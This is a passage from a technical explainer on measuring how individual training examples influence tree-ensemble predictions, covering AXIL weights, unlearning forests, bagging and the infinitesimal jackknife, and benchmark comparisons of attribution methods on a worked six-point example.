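If the structure of the trees is fixed, $W_t$ is a fixed matrix. Every starting prediction is the mean label, so the starting predictions are $K_0\,y$, where every entry of the matrix $K_0$ is $1/N$. Now suppose that $\hat y_{t-1} = K_{t-1}\,y$ for some matrix $K_{t-1}$. Substituting this into the update gives $\hat y_t = K_t\,y$ with

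$$K_t = K_{t-1} + \eta\,W_t\,(I - K_{t-1})$$

By induction, the final predictions are $K y$, where $K$ is the matrix after the last tree. Row $i$ of $K$ contains the weights for the prediction on example $i$. Geertsema and Lu call these AXIL weights.

Many sets of weights would add up to the same prediction for one particular list of labels, but $K$ is the only matrix that gives the right predictions for every possible list of labels with these tree structures. If one label is 1 and the others are 0, the predictions equal that label's column of the matrix, so any two matrices that always give the same predictions must have identical columns.

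### The backward pass

Computing the whole of $K$ is impractical for large datasets. With a million training examples, it would take up 8 terabytes. An explanation of one prediction needs only one row, and the residuals provide a shortcut to it. Subtracting both sides of the recursion from $I$ gives

$$I - K_t = (I - \eta W_t)(I - K_{t-1})$$

Each tree therefore multiplies the vector of residuals by $I - \eta W_t$. To explain a prediction, one can write the example's final residual in terms of the residuals before the last tree, then work backwards through the earlier trees to the labels.

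T has the same features as P4, so the two always share a leaf and get the same prediction. The last tree splits on B and puts P4 in a leaf with P1 and P2. P4's residual after that tree is its previous residual minus half the average of the three points' previous residuals. This equals 5/6 of P4's previous residual minus 1/6 of P1's and 1/6 of P2's. The next step rewrites these previous residuals in the same way, using the first tree. The final step replaces each starting residual with the point's label minus the mean label.

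| P4's final residual in terms of | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals after tree 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Residuals after tree 1 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Residuals at the start | −1/9 | −1/9 | 1/18 | 25/36 | −5/36 | −5/36 |
| Labels | −11/72 | −11/72 | 1/72 | 47/72 | −13/72 | −13/72 |

The prediction is P4's label minus this residual, so the weights for T are 11/72, 11/72, −1/72, 25/72, 13/72 and 13/72. They add up to 1, and multiplying them by the labels gives

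$$\frac{11\cdot 0 + 11\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 3 + 25\cdot 4 + 13\cdot 8 + 13\cdot 10}{72} = \frac{353}{72}$$

which is exactly the booster's prediction.

In general, if $h_t$ is the row of coefficients for the residuals after tree $t$, written as a column, the backward step is

$$h_{t-1} = h_t - \eta\,W_t^\top h_t$$

Each step only averages $N$ numbers within leaves, so explaining one prediction takes time of order $TN$ for $T$ trees. A case whose features match no training example needs a slightly different recursion, which takes the same amount of time. Geertsema and Lu explained ten predictions of a model with 100 trees and 10 million training examples in about two minutes.

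The computation uses only the learning rate and the list of which examples share a leaf in each tree. If each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, the computation also needs a record of which rows were in each sample. LightGBM, the library Geertsema and Lu used, does not provide this information, so their code works only with row sampling turned off.

### P3's negative weight

A single tree or a forest averages labels, so its weights are never negative. Boosting can produce negative weights because it averages residuals, which are labels minus earlier predictions.

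Suppose P3's label rises by 1 while both splits stay the same. The starting mean rises by 1/6, or 12/72. This lowers the residuals of P4, P5 and P6 by the same amount, so the first tree's output for T falls by half of that, 6/72. P1 and P2 share a leaf with P3 in the first tree, so their predictions after this tree each rise by 1/4, while P4's rises by 1/12. The residuals that the second tree averages for T fall by the same amounts, so its output for T falls by 7/72. T's prediction therefore changes by 12/72 − 6/72 − 7/72 = −1/72.

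The second tree overcorrects for T. It lowers its estimate for everyone with B = 0 because the first tree raised its predictions for P1 and P2, but T did not get that increase. A user who reads the weights as a list of precedents would struggle to interpret P3, because raising P3's label lowers the prediction for T.

The weights are also little help in ranking examples by their importance to the whole model. When every tree trains on all the rows, each column of $K$ sums to 1, so every example has the same total weight across the training predictions.

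### Why log-loss boosting has no exact weights

AXIL works only if every step from the labels to the prediction is linear in the labels. The usual squared penalty on leaf values preserves this linearity, but a penalty on their absolute values breaks it by setting small leaf values to exactly zero. Boosting with absolute error also breaks linearity, because each tree then fits only the signs of the residuals.

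The most important exception is classification. Boosted classifiers usually minimise the log-loss, which penalises the model according to how low a probability it gave to the correct class. With labels of 0 and 1 and a share $\bar y$ of positive examples, such a model starts from the log-odds

$$g_0 = \log\frac{\bar y}{1 - \bar y}$$

The starting value is already non-linear in the labels. It depends only on the number of positive labels, so a weighted sum would have to give every label the same weight $c$. With six examples, three of them positive, the log-odds are 0, so $c$ would have to be 0. With only one of the six positive, the log-odds are $\log(1/5)$, or about −1.61, so $c$ would have to be −1.61. Geertsema and Lu prove that no weights work for any training set with at least three examples and both classes present.

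Later trees add further non-linearity because each residual is the label minus a probability, and the model computes that probability by applying an S-shaped function to its current score. The final score would be linear again only if the non-linear terms cancelled exactly.

Single classification trees and forests that predict probabilities still have exact weights on the training labels, because the share of positive labels in a leaf is an average of zeros and ones. A bank can therefore read off the weights of a forest that predicts the probability of default, but not those of a typical boosted classifier.

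For models without exact weights, Geertsema and Lu suggest using the derivative of the prediction with respect to each label. For smooth parametric models, their formula for this derivative contains an inverse Hessian, as the influence function does. They leave open how accurate this approximation would be. Labels in classification can only be 0 or 1, so the smallest change is a flip, which may be too large for a derivative to describe well.

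### What a weight measures

An AXIL weight is how much a prediction would change if one training label increased by one unit and every tree kept its structure. Geertsema and Lu state that it is not the effect of leaving the example out or of retraining. Other scores for boosted trees measure different quantities. When Geertsema and Lu changed labels and held the structure fixed, the resulting changes in predictions had an average correlation of about 0.67 with TREX scores and 0.28 with BoostIn scores, while AXIL weights match those changes by construction.

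For a single tree, there is a simple relation between the weight and the effect of a deletion. Deleting an example from a leaf has the same effect on the leaf value as changing its label to the average of the other labels there. If $w_i$ is the example's weight and $\bar y_{-i}$ is that average, then with the structure fixed the prediction changes by

$$w_i\,(\bar y_{-i} - y_i)$$

In the one-split tree, P4, P5 and P6 all have weight 1/3 for T. The formula correctly gives the effects of deleting them as 5/3, −1/3 and −4/3. Examples with the same weight can therefore have effects that differ in size and direction, depending on how each example's label compares with its neighbours'. Subtracting an example's term from the sum also gives the wrong effect. Removing P4's term of 4/3 would lower the sum for T from 7.33 to 6, whereas deleting P4 raises the prediction to 9.

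The weights also don't predict how a prediction changes when the analyst corrects a label and retrains the model. P3 has weight zero for T in the one-split tree, but if its label rises from 3 to anything above 4, the split on B has the lower squared error and the prediction for T drops from 7.33 to 2. In the two-tree booster, P3's weight implies that raising its label from 3 to 5 would lower the prediction for T by 2/72. Retraining with the new label reverses the order of the splits and lowers the prediction by 34/72, and deleting P3 lowers it by 0.70.

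## Letting the tree structure change: retraining, unlearning and bagging

Label weights and fixed-structure estimates both miss P3's effect on the one-split tree because deleting P3 changes the split. Measuring such an effect requires trees grown without P3. An analyst can get them by retraining, by repairing the existing trees or, in a bagged forest, by selecting the trees whose random samples lack P3.

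### Retraining on many subsets

LOO retraining always starts from the full training set, so it misses effects that appear only when other examples are missing too. For example, removing P1 changes the one-split tree's prediction for T only if other examples, such as P3, are also missing.

Data Shapley averages over all such situations. Ghorbani and Zou, who proposed it in *Data Shapley* (2019), measure how much an example improves a model's performance when it joins a subset of the other examples. Brophy and colleagues write the version for the loss on one target case as

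$$\phi_i = C\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{\ell\big(y_T, f_S(x_T)\big) - \ell\big(y_T, f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x_T)\big)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $D$ is the training set and $f_S$ is the model trained on the subset $S$. The denominator gives every subset size the same total weight. With $C = 1/n$ this is the usual Shapley value, but Ghorbani and Zou do not require the scores to add up to a fixed total, so $C$ can be any constant.

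Calculating Data Shapley exactly requires a model for every subset of the training examples. A hundred examples have more than $10^{30}$ subsets, so nobody does the exact calculation for a general model. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed several approximation algorithms in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*.

SubSample, which Feldman and Zhang introduced in 2020 to study memorisation in neural networks, simplifies the problem by using subsets of only one size, $m$. It compares models trained with example $i$ to models trained without it:

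$$\mathrm{Sub}(i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_T, f_{S}(x_T))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_T, f_{S'\cup\{i\}}(x_T))\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random set of $m$ other examples and $S'$ is a random set of $m-1$ others. With the terms in this order, a positive score marks a proponent, as before.

SubSample uses the same set of models to estimate the influence of every row. Brophy and colleagues trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the rows, so a given row was in the training data of about 2,800 models and missing from about 1,200. This is fewer models than LOO retraining needs if the table has more than 4,000 rows. But the difference between the average for models trained with a row and the average for those trained without it has a standard error of about 3.5% of the standard deviation across individual models, and a single row's effect is often smaller than that. SubSample also measures influence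 in a training set 30% smaller than the full one, where the choice of split may be less stable.

### Forests that can delete a row

Privacy law has produced a cheaper way to retrain trees. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and a model trained on someone's record may still depend on it. Machine unlearning is the task of updating a trained model as if certain examples had never been in the training set. If $A$ is the training algorithm and $U$ the unlearning algorithm, unlearning is exact when, for every possible model $h$,

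$$\Pr\big[U(A(D), D, i) = h\big] = \Pr\big[A(D\setminus\{i\}) = h\big]$$

The definition compares probabilities because training may involve randomness. Under this definition, an exact unlearning algorithm can also be used for leave-one-out retraining, including any changes to the tree's structure.

*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduces DaRE ("data removal-enabled"), a random forest designed for this purpose. Each node stores enough statistics to rescore its candidate splits without going back to the data. For classification, these are counts of rows and of positive labels. For squared error, the count and the sum of the targets on each side are enough. The root of the one-split tree would store the following.

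| Candidate split | Feature = 0 | Feature = 1 | Feature = 0, without P3 | Feature = 1, without P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 rows, sum 5 | 3 rows, sum 22 | 2 rows, sum 2 | 3 rows, sum 22 |
| B | 3 rows, sum 6 | 3 rows, sum 21 | 3 rows, sum 6 | 2 rows, sum 18 |

A split's total is the squared sum on each side divided by that side's count, added over both sides. The split with the highest total has the lowest squared error. With P3, the totals are 169.7 for A and 159 for B. Without P3, they are 163.3 for A and 174 for B, so the algorithm must switch to B and rebuild everything below the root.

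In a larger tree, the algorithm follows the deleted example's path down from the root and updates the statistics at each node. If a different split now scores better, the algorithm collects the training rows stored at the leaves below that node and regrows only that subtree. If no split changes, it updates one leaf and stops, and the time this update takes doesn't depend on the number of training rows unless a stored threshold has become invalid and needs replacing.

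Two other features of DaRE make rebuilding rarer and faster. It considers only a small random sample of thresholds per feature (5 to 25 were usually enough), and it can choose the splits in the top layers at random. The nodes in those layers hold the most rows and would take the longest to rebuild, but a random split needs replacing only when one of its sides becomes empty. In tests on 13 real datasets and a synthetic one, DaRE typically deleted rows 100 to 10,000 times as fast as retraining, and predictive performance fell by less than 1%. In the worst case, where the root split changes in every tree, DaRE is no faster than retraining.

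Brophy and Lowd prove that deletion from a DaRE forest is exact. Their proof covers only DaRE forests, so it doesn't show how an ordinary forest would respond. Another advantage of DaRE over retraining with a new random seed is that the parts of the forest the deletion doesn't affect stay the same, so differences between seeds don't obscure the example's influence. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses unlearning to explain forests by the influence of their training examples.

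HedgeCut, which Schelter and colleagues published in 2021, prepares for deletions during training. It tests which splits are robust, meaning that a fixed number of deletions could not change them. For every other split, it also grows the subtree that would be needed if deletions changed the split. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2023), deleting an example then leaves the robust splits alone and updates the leaf statistics. Switching to a prepared subtree is quick, but the robustness test covers only a limited number of deletions, about 0.1% of the dataset. This limit is a serious restriction for a company with many erasure requests, but it matters less for LOO scores, which need one deletion at a time.

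*DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work by placing each training example in only a share $q$ of the trees. With $T$ trees and $n$ examples, a deletion affects $qT$ trees with about $qn$ examples each. Retraining them involves $q^2Tn$ examples instead of $Tn$, so $q = 0.1$ makes it about 100 times as fast. DynFrs also postpones the rebuilding. When a deletion changes a split, the algorithm discards the subtree and tags the node, and a later prediction regrows only the path it needs. The method is exact, and Wang and colleagues report deletions 4,000 to 1.5 million times as fast as naive retraining.

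Boosted trees are harder to repair, because a changed split in one tree alters the residuals and may change the splits in any later tree. Wang and colleagues describe OnlineBoosting, a 2023 method for boosted trees, as approximate because it cannot fully remove the influence of deleted data. *FUTURE* (2025), which covers tree ensembles in general, aims for a model close to the retrained one. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) describes such approximate methods as giving up a complete guarantee in exchange for speed. An approximation may be good enough for a company that needs its model to keep working well after a deletion, but it is riskier for an influence score, because the effect of a single row can easily be smaller than the approximation error.

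### How bagging turns a jump into a slope

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", grows each tree on a random resample of the training rows and averages the trees' predictions. The average over all possible resamples cannot change abruptly, even though each individual tree still can.

The simplest case is a forest in which every tree's sample contains the other five points and contains P3 with probability $r$. A tree with P3 predicts 22/3 for T, and a tree without it predicts 2. The expected prediction is

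$$\tfrac{22}{3}\,r + 2\,(1-r) = 2 + \tfrac{16}{3}\,r$$

As $r$ decreases from 1 to 0, the prediction falls linearly from 22/3 to 2, whereas a single tree's prediction jumps when P3's weight reaches 0.4. The derivative with respect to $r$ is 16/3, so it includes the effect of the structural change, which the derivative with respect to P3's weight omitted.

In ordinary bagging, each tree is grown on a sample of $n$ draws with replacement. Let $p_k$ be the probability of drawing example $k$, normally $1/n$, and let $N_k$ be the number of times it appears in a sample. A particular sequence of draws then has probability $\prod_k p_k^{N_k}$. The expected prediction is the sum, over all possible sequences, of this probability times the prediction of the resulting tree, so it is a polynomial of degree $n$ in the $p_k$, however irregular the individual trees are.

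Efron's *Estimation and Accuracy After Model Selection* uses this for a choice much like the one between A and B. In a trial of a cholesterol drug with 164 men, an analyst fits a curve to the men's improvements and lets the data determine its degree. The full dataset selects a cubic, but only 34% of 4,000 resamples do, and the cubic fits give much higher estimates for one of the men than the other fits do. The standard error that allows for this choice is typically about 1.5 times the usual one, which treats the cubic as given. The fixed-structure assumption has the same flaw, because it treats a structure that the data selected as if someone had specified it beforehand.

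### The infinitesimal jackknife

A jackknife removes examples one at a time. The infinitesimal jackknife instead reduces an example's weight by a tiny amount and takes the derivative, as an influence function does. It needs no Hessian and no derivative of any tree when applied to a bagged forest.

Let $t$ be the prediction of one tree for T and let $S(p)$ be the expected prediction when the draws have probabilities $p$. Changing the probabilities from $1/n$ to $p$ multiplies the probability of a sample by

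$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} (n p_k)^{N_k}$$

so $S(p)$ is the average of $t$ over ordinary samples, each weighted by this ratio. Now shift a small amount $\varepsilon$ of probability towards example $i$, so that $np_i = 1 + (n-1)\varepsilon$ and $np_k = 1 - \varepsilon$ for every other example. Since the counts in a sample add up to $n$, the ratio is approximately

$$1 + (n-1)\varepsilon N_i - \varepsilon(n - N_i) = 1 + n\varepsilon\,(N_i - 1)$$

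The average of $N_i$ is 1, so multiplying by $t$ and averaging gives

$$S(p) \approx S_0 + n\varepsilon\,\operatorname{Cov}(N_i, t)$$

where $S_0$ is the original prediction. Deleting example $i$ means reducing $p_i$ to zero, which requires $\varepsilon = -1/(n-1)$. The estimated effect of the deletion is then

$$-\frac{n}{n-1}\operatorname{Cov}(N_i, t)$$

An example has a large influence if trees with more copies of it make systematically different predictions, whether the copies change a leaf value or a split. For the constant model that predicts the mean of the six targets, the formula gives −1.1 for P6, which is exact because $t$ is linear in the counts.

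The forest also gives the effect of deleting example $i$, without growing new trees. About 37% of the samples contain no copy of example $i$, and their $n$ draws are spread evenly over the other examples. The trees grown on these samples form a forest trained without example $i$, except that each sample has $n$ draws instead of $n-1$. The effect of the deletion is the average prediction of these trees minus the prediction of the whole forest. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) uses this method, called the jackknife-after-bootstrap, alongside the infinitesimal jackknife. Both methods also work for random forests that restrict the choice of features at each split.

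The six-point example is easiest to work through with subagging, also called subbagging, in which each tree gets a sample drawn without replacement. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six points. A forest with one one-split tree for each choice predicts 5.82 for T. (One sample, with P1, P2, P5 and P6, produces a tie, and its tree counts here as the average of the two possible outputs, 9 and 1.)

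Five of the trees were trained without P3. They predict 3, 2, 5, 2 and 2, with a mean of 2.80, so deleting P3 lowers the forest's prediction by 3.02. Retraining would give exactly the same result, because a forest trained on the other five points, again with four points per tree, would consist of the same five trees.

| Deleted example | Change for the one-split tree | Change for the subagged forest |
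|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | +0.64 |
| P2 | 0 | +0.44 |
| P3 | −5.33 | −3.02 |
| P4 | +1.67 | +2.38 |
| P5 | −0.33 | +0.18 |
| P6 | −1.33 | −0.62 |

P3 still has the largest effect, but P1 and P2 now also matter because T shares a leaf with them in some of the trees that split on B. Bagging has changed the model, as smoothing the gates of a soft tree did, but random forests are bagged in normal use, so an analyst with a forest is explaining the model the organisation already has.

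With samples drawn without replacement, an example is either in a sample or not, and the covariance formula becomes exact. If each example has probability $p$ of being in a sample and $I_i$ is 1 when example $i$ is in it, the effect of deleting the example is

$$-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(I_i, t)}{1-p}$$

For P3 the covariance is 1.007 and $p = 2/3$, which gives −3.02 again.

Statisticians mainly use these covariances to estimate how much the forest's prediction would vary from one training set to another, by summing their squares. Wager and colleagues give the example of the 1982 Dodge Rampage, which is part car and part pickup truck. A forest predicted its fuel economy almost perfectly, at about 32 miles per gallon, but with an unusually large standard error of 2. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) proves that the variance estimate is valid for a large class of forests grown on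 small subsamples. *Smoothing Effects of Bagging* (Buja and Stuetzle, 2016) studies the full expansion, in which these covariances are the first-order terms and the higher-order terms describe the joint effects of several examples.

### Bagged one-split trees

Bühlmann and Yu use a simple predictor to show how much bagging can help near a jump. It outputs 1 if the mean of the data is at most $x$, and 0 otherwise. If $x$ equals the true mean, the output is 1 for about half of all possible datasets, however large they are, so its variance is 1/4. The bagged version outputs the share of resamples whose mean is at most $x$. In large samples this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Bagging therefore divides the variance by three at the point where the predictor is least stable. It lowers the mean squared error as long as $x$ is within about 2.3 standard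 errors of the true mean.

The variance of 1/12 does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the bagged predictor may still give quite different answers on two separate datasets. Deleting one row is a much smaller change, and it moves the bagged output by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The original output usually stays the same but occasionally flips from 0 to 1.

Bühlmann and Yu prove their results on one-split trees for subagging, because the ordinary bootstrap fails for split points. Subagging reduces the variance and the mean squared error in a band of width order $n^{-1/3}$ around the best split point. *When does Subagging Work?* (2024) stresses that this result is local. But a tree with many splits has many such bands, which helps explain why bagging improves large trees across the whole range of inputs. MARS, whose predictions have kinks but no jumps, gains very little from bagging.

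### A stability guarantee for any model

Soloff and colleagues go further and prove that bagging stabilises any algorithm with bounded predictions, with no assumptions about the data. Recall that an algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if at most a share $\delta$ of the possible deletions move a prediction by more than $\varepsilon$. Scale the predictions to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that each example independently has probability $p$ of entering a sample. With infinitely many samples, the bagged algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable whenever

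$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Other ways of sampling add a small correction.

The covariances from the infinitesimal jackknife explain where the bound comes from. The indicators $I_1, \dots, I_n$ are independent and each has variance $p(1-p)$, so together they can account for no more than the total variance of a tree's prediction. For numbers between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4:

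$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(I_i,t)^2}{p(1-p)} \le \operatorname{Var}(t) \le \frac14$$

Deleting example $i$ changes the prediction by $-\operatorname{Cov}(I_i,t)/(1-p)$, so the squares of all $n$ changes add up to at most $\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a share $\delta$ of the changes were larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, their squares would add up to more than $n\delta\varepsilon^2$, and the bound follows. The limited variance of the trees' predictions limits the sum of the squared changes, so only a few examples can have a large effect.

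With 10,000 examples and $p = 1/2$, at most 1% of deletions can move a prediction by more than 5% of its range. Soloff and colleagues show that no general bound for subagging can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee to deletions of several examples at once.

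The theorem concerns a typical deletion, while an explanation usually concerns the most influential one. The guarantee is much weaker for that example, since deleting it can move the prediction by up to $p$, or half the range when $p = 1/2$. Soloff and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches this limit by memorising its data, returning 1 for any input in its sample and 0 for all others. Smaller samples lower the limit, but each tree then learns from less data. Bagging therefore doesn't rule out examples like P3, but it does provide a way to find them using the existing trees.

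### Finite forests and boosting

These results describe an average over all possible resamples, but real forests often have only a few hundred trees. Wager and colleagues show that chance differences between the trees often cause most of the error. With $B$ trees whose predictions have variance $v$, the estimated covariance for each example has a random error of about $\sqrt{v/B}$.

This error is large compared with the effect of an ordinary training example. If the trees' predictions have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the whole forest is about $\rho v$, and a typical covariance is about $\sqrt{\rho v/n}$. The random error is at least as large as a typical covariance until the forest has $n/\rho$ trees. With 10,000 examples and a correlation of 0.1, that is 100,000 trees. With only 500 trees, an example with an exceptionally large effect can stand out, but most of the ranking would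 be noise.

Random errors add a predictable amount to the sum of squares, so Wager and colleagues subtract that amount when estimating the overall variance. This reduces the number of trees required from the order of $n^{1.5}$ to the order of $n$. No such correction exists for a single example's score, because its error is equally likely to be positive or negative. The jackknife-after-bootstrap needs about 1.7 times as many trees as the infinitesimal jackknife for the same accuracy. The stability guarantee also weakens in a finite forest, and Soloff and colleagues note that matching the ideal version takes on the order of $n$ trees.

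A boosted ensemble gets none of these benefits if every tree trains on all the rows. It doesn't average over resamples, so its prediction still jumps when a split changes, and it contains no trees grown without P3. Soloff and colleagues note that bagging is likewise only as stable as its base algorithm if every sample contains the whole training set. Many boosting libraries can draw a random subset of rows for each tree, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a tree whose own sample lacks P3 still fits residuals from earlier trees that may have trained on it.

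An analyst can instead bag the whole booster, training many complete ensembles on different samples and averaging them. The stability theorem applies if the predictions are bounded, and the ensembles trained without P3 show the effect of deleting it. But 200 samples require training 200 boosters, and the scores describe their average. A bank that makes decisions with a single booster would still have to retrain it without P3 to learn how P3 affected it.

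## How the methods compare when the model is retrained

Retraining a booster without P3 shows exactly how P3 affected it, but doing this for every row of a large table is slow. A faster score is a good substitute if the prediction changes when an analyst deletes the rows it ranks highest and retrains. Researchers have tested this on real datasets, usually by deleting many rows at once. Which method performs best depends partly on how they measure the change.

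### The remove-and-retrain test

The standard evaluation ranks the training examples by their scores for one test case. The analyst deletes the top-ranked examples, retrains the model from scratch, and records how much the prediction or its loss changes. A random ranking provides the baseline. In a variant, the analyst changes the labels of the top examples instead of deleting them.

Retraining chooses the splits again, so the result reflects any changes in tree structure. This makes it a fair test of methods that assume the structure stays fixed.

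*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists a version of this test, known as brittleness, alongside two other measures that need retraining. LOO correlation compares each example's score with the effect of deleting that example alone. For the linear datamodeling score, the analyst trains models on many subsets of the data, adds up the scores of the examples in each subset, and checks whether the totals put the subsets in the same order as the models' actual outputs. Remove-and-retrain is less demanding than either because it uses only the top of the ranking and ignores the size of the scores.

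It is still expensive. With 100 test cases and five sizes of deletion, each method needs 500 retrained models per dataset.

### Eight methods on 22 datasets

Brophy and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on boosted trees, using 22 datasets and four implementations (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn's). The eight methods were BoostIn, TREX, TreeSim, LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, the SinglePoint version of LeafInfluence, SubSample and LOO retraining.

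Brophy and colleagues ran five tests, two of which concern a single prediction. In one, they deleted between 0.1% and 2% of the training examples, starting with the strongest proponents, and measured how much the loss on the test case rose. In the other, they changed the labels of the top examples. In the remaining three, they ranked examples by their influence on a group of test cases, then deleted the top examples, gave them wrong labels, or used the ranking to look for labels that were already wrong and correct them.

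BoostIn was the best or equal to the best in most of the tests, even though LeafInfluence takes more than 10,000 times as long and could run only on the smaller datasets. For squared-error boosting, LeafInfluence is the more faithful calculation because, unlike BoostIn, it follows an example's effect through the later trees, but this did not measurably improve its results here. Both methods ignore changes in tree structure, and once the trees are regrown, ignoring those changes may matter more than whether a method follows effects through later trees.

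### Leave-one-out scores and groups

LOO retraining, which many researchers treat as the gold standard, reliably found the single most influential example. For groups of examples, however, its ranking was surprisingly poor. It was barely better than random, and deleting its top two examples had less effect on average than deleting the top one alone.

If training is deterministic, no other method can beat LOO on single examples, because the LOO score is the outcome of the test. LOO fails with groups, however. Brophy and colleagues suggest that this is because a single deletion often changes the trees' structure and such changes are not additive.

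The two-tree booster allows a direct check. If T's true target is again 5, the LOO ranking by squared error puts P4 first and P6 second.

| Deleted | Prediction after retraining | Change | Change with the splits held fixed | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | 7.90 | +3.00 | +0.83 | 8.40 |
| P6 | 4.07 | −0.83 | −0.83 | 0.85 |
| P4 and P6 | 4.90 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.001 |

Deleting both P4 and P6 barely changes the prediction. Their separate effects add up to zero when the splits are held fixed, which is close to the effect of deleting both, but they add up to +2.17 with retraining, which is badly wrong. Most of P4's large effect comes from the second tree switching from B to A. When P6 is deleted as well, that tree switches back to B, so the effect disappears.

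Deleting P4 and P5 works far better. It raises the prediction to 8.44 and the squared error by 11.8, although P5 is only fourth in the LOO ranking. An analyst who recalculated the ranking after deleting P4 would choose P5 next, but this requires another round of retraining for every row deleted.

So the proposed mechanism can produce the observed failure. It may not be the whole explanation, because a group's effect can differ from the sum of its members' effects even in models that have no structure to change. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes two ways this happens in linear regression. In amplification, a group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects. A typical case is a cluster of similar points far from the rest of the data, where deleting one point changes little because the others still hold the line in place. In cancellation, a group has a smaller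 effect than some of its own members. The paper constructs a case where the two points with the largest individual effects, both positive, have less effect together than one of them has alone.

With squared error, deletions can also cancel in a simpler way. If the model predicts the mean of the six targets, 4.5, and the true target is also 4.5, any deletion that moves the mean raises the loss. P6 ranks first, because deleting it lowers the mean to 3.4 and raises the squared error by 1.21. P1 ranks second, because deleting it raises the mean to 5.4 and the squared error by 0.81. Deleting both gives a mean of 4.25 and raises the squared error by only 0.06. The separate effects on the prediction sum to −0.2, close to the true joint effect of −0.25, but a ranking by loss does not show that they have opposite signs.

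With log-loss, two deletions that each raise the loss can't push a prediction in opposite directions. Log-loss always falls as the model gives the correct class a higher probability, so both deletions must lower that probability. Adult, where Brophy and colleagues observed that the top deletion altered the trees, is a classification problem, so opposite directions are not the reason there.

Randomness in training could also explain the failure. If a library samples rows or features at random, deleting one row may also change the later draws, much as a new random seed would. The top LOO example could then be the one whose deletion produced the most unusual draw, and a second deletion would replace that draw with another. Averaging over several seeds would reveal this. But the booster above uses no randomness, so the failure can occur without it.

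The best argument for the structural explanation is that BoostIn did well on the same groups. BoostIn also gives each example a single score, so amplification and cancellation of the kind found in linear regression should hurt it too. But only the LOO scores include the effect of switching from one split to another. These sudden switches can push a prediction either way, and further deletions can undo them, whereas the effects of deleting examples accumulate when those examples pull a leaf value in the same direction. This would explain how a score that leaves out structural changes can choose better groups than one that measures them exactly. A more decisive test would delete the same groups twice, once with full retraining and once with the splits held fixed, and compare how well the individual effects add up.

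The test measures how well a method chooses a group of rows to delete, since deleting even 0.1% of a training set of 8,000 rows means deleting eight. These results therefore don't make LOO retraining a poor measure of influence. It directly measures what one person's record did to a prediction, which BoostIn only approximates.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two models can have identical scores for every individual example and still respond quite differently to combinations of examples. Adding up those scores cannot distinguish the two models, so a better score for each example would not solve the problem of groups. The paper instead fits a nonlinear function that predicts the outcome for a whole subset directly.

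### AXIL on 20 regression datasets

AXIL, which gives the exact weight of each training label in a squared-error booster, was not among the eight methods. In 2026 Geertsema and Lu compared it with BoostIn, TREX and LeafInfluence on 20 regression datasets of 252 to 10,000 rows. They trained LightGBM models with 100 trees on 80% of each dataset and explained up to 100 predictions on the remaining 20%. They again deleted between 0.1% and 2% of the training examples.

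They changed the test to rank examples by the absolute size of their scores, so a large negative score counted as much as a large positive one. They also measured the absolute change in the prediction, averaged over the five deletion sizes, instead of the rise in the loss. The table shows five of the datasets, with results in the units of each dataset's target.

| Dataset | AXIL | BoostIn | TREX | LeafInfluence | Random |
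|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 13.99 | 7.16 | 9.75 | 6.28 | 1.33 |
| Concrete | 3.84 | 3.27 | 3.39 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| Boston | 1.81 | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| CPU | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.01 | not run | 0.43 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

AXIL had the highest average on 14 datasets, was statistically tied with the best method on another four, and lost to BoostIn on two. This summary overstates AXIL's lead because it applies a significance test only to the datasets where AXIL came behind. On nine of the 14, at least one rival was not significantly worse, which leaves AXIL as the sole winner on five datasets. BoostIn was the sole winner on two. Counting ties, AXIL was among the best on 18 datasets, BoostIn on 11 and TREX on nine.

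Geertsema and Lu play down the two losses because the changes were small, which they take to mean that no method had found strongly influential examples. But the size of a change depends on the units of the target. Relative to random deletion, the energy dataset has some of the most influential examples in the study. Deleting BoostIn's choices there moved predictions seven times as far as deleting random examples. On Boston, which the paper counts among the datasets with highly influential examples, deleting AXIL's choices moved predictions 2.7 times as far as random deletion. BoostIn's lead of about 20% on energy is therefore real.

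LeafInfluence was too slow for datasets with more than 2,000 rows. It ranked last of the four methods on 11 of the 14 datasets where it ran and ahead of TREX on the other three. AXIL was the fastest on every dataset. It took 0.15 seconds for ten predictions on the largest dataset, while BoostIn took 1.33 seconds, a difference few users would notice at that scale.

### Why label weights find good groups

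AXIL's success is odd at first sight, because its weights measure sensitivity to labels, not the effect of deletion and retraining.

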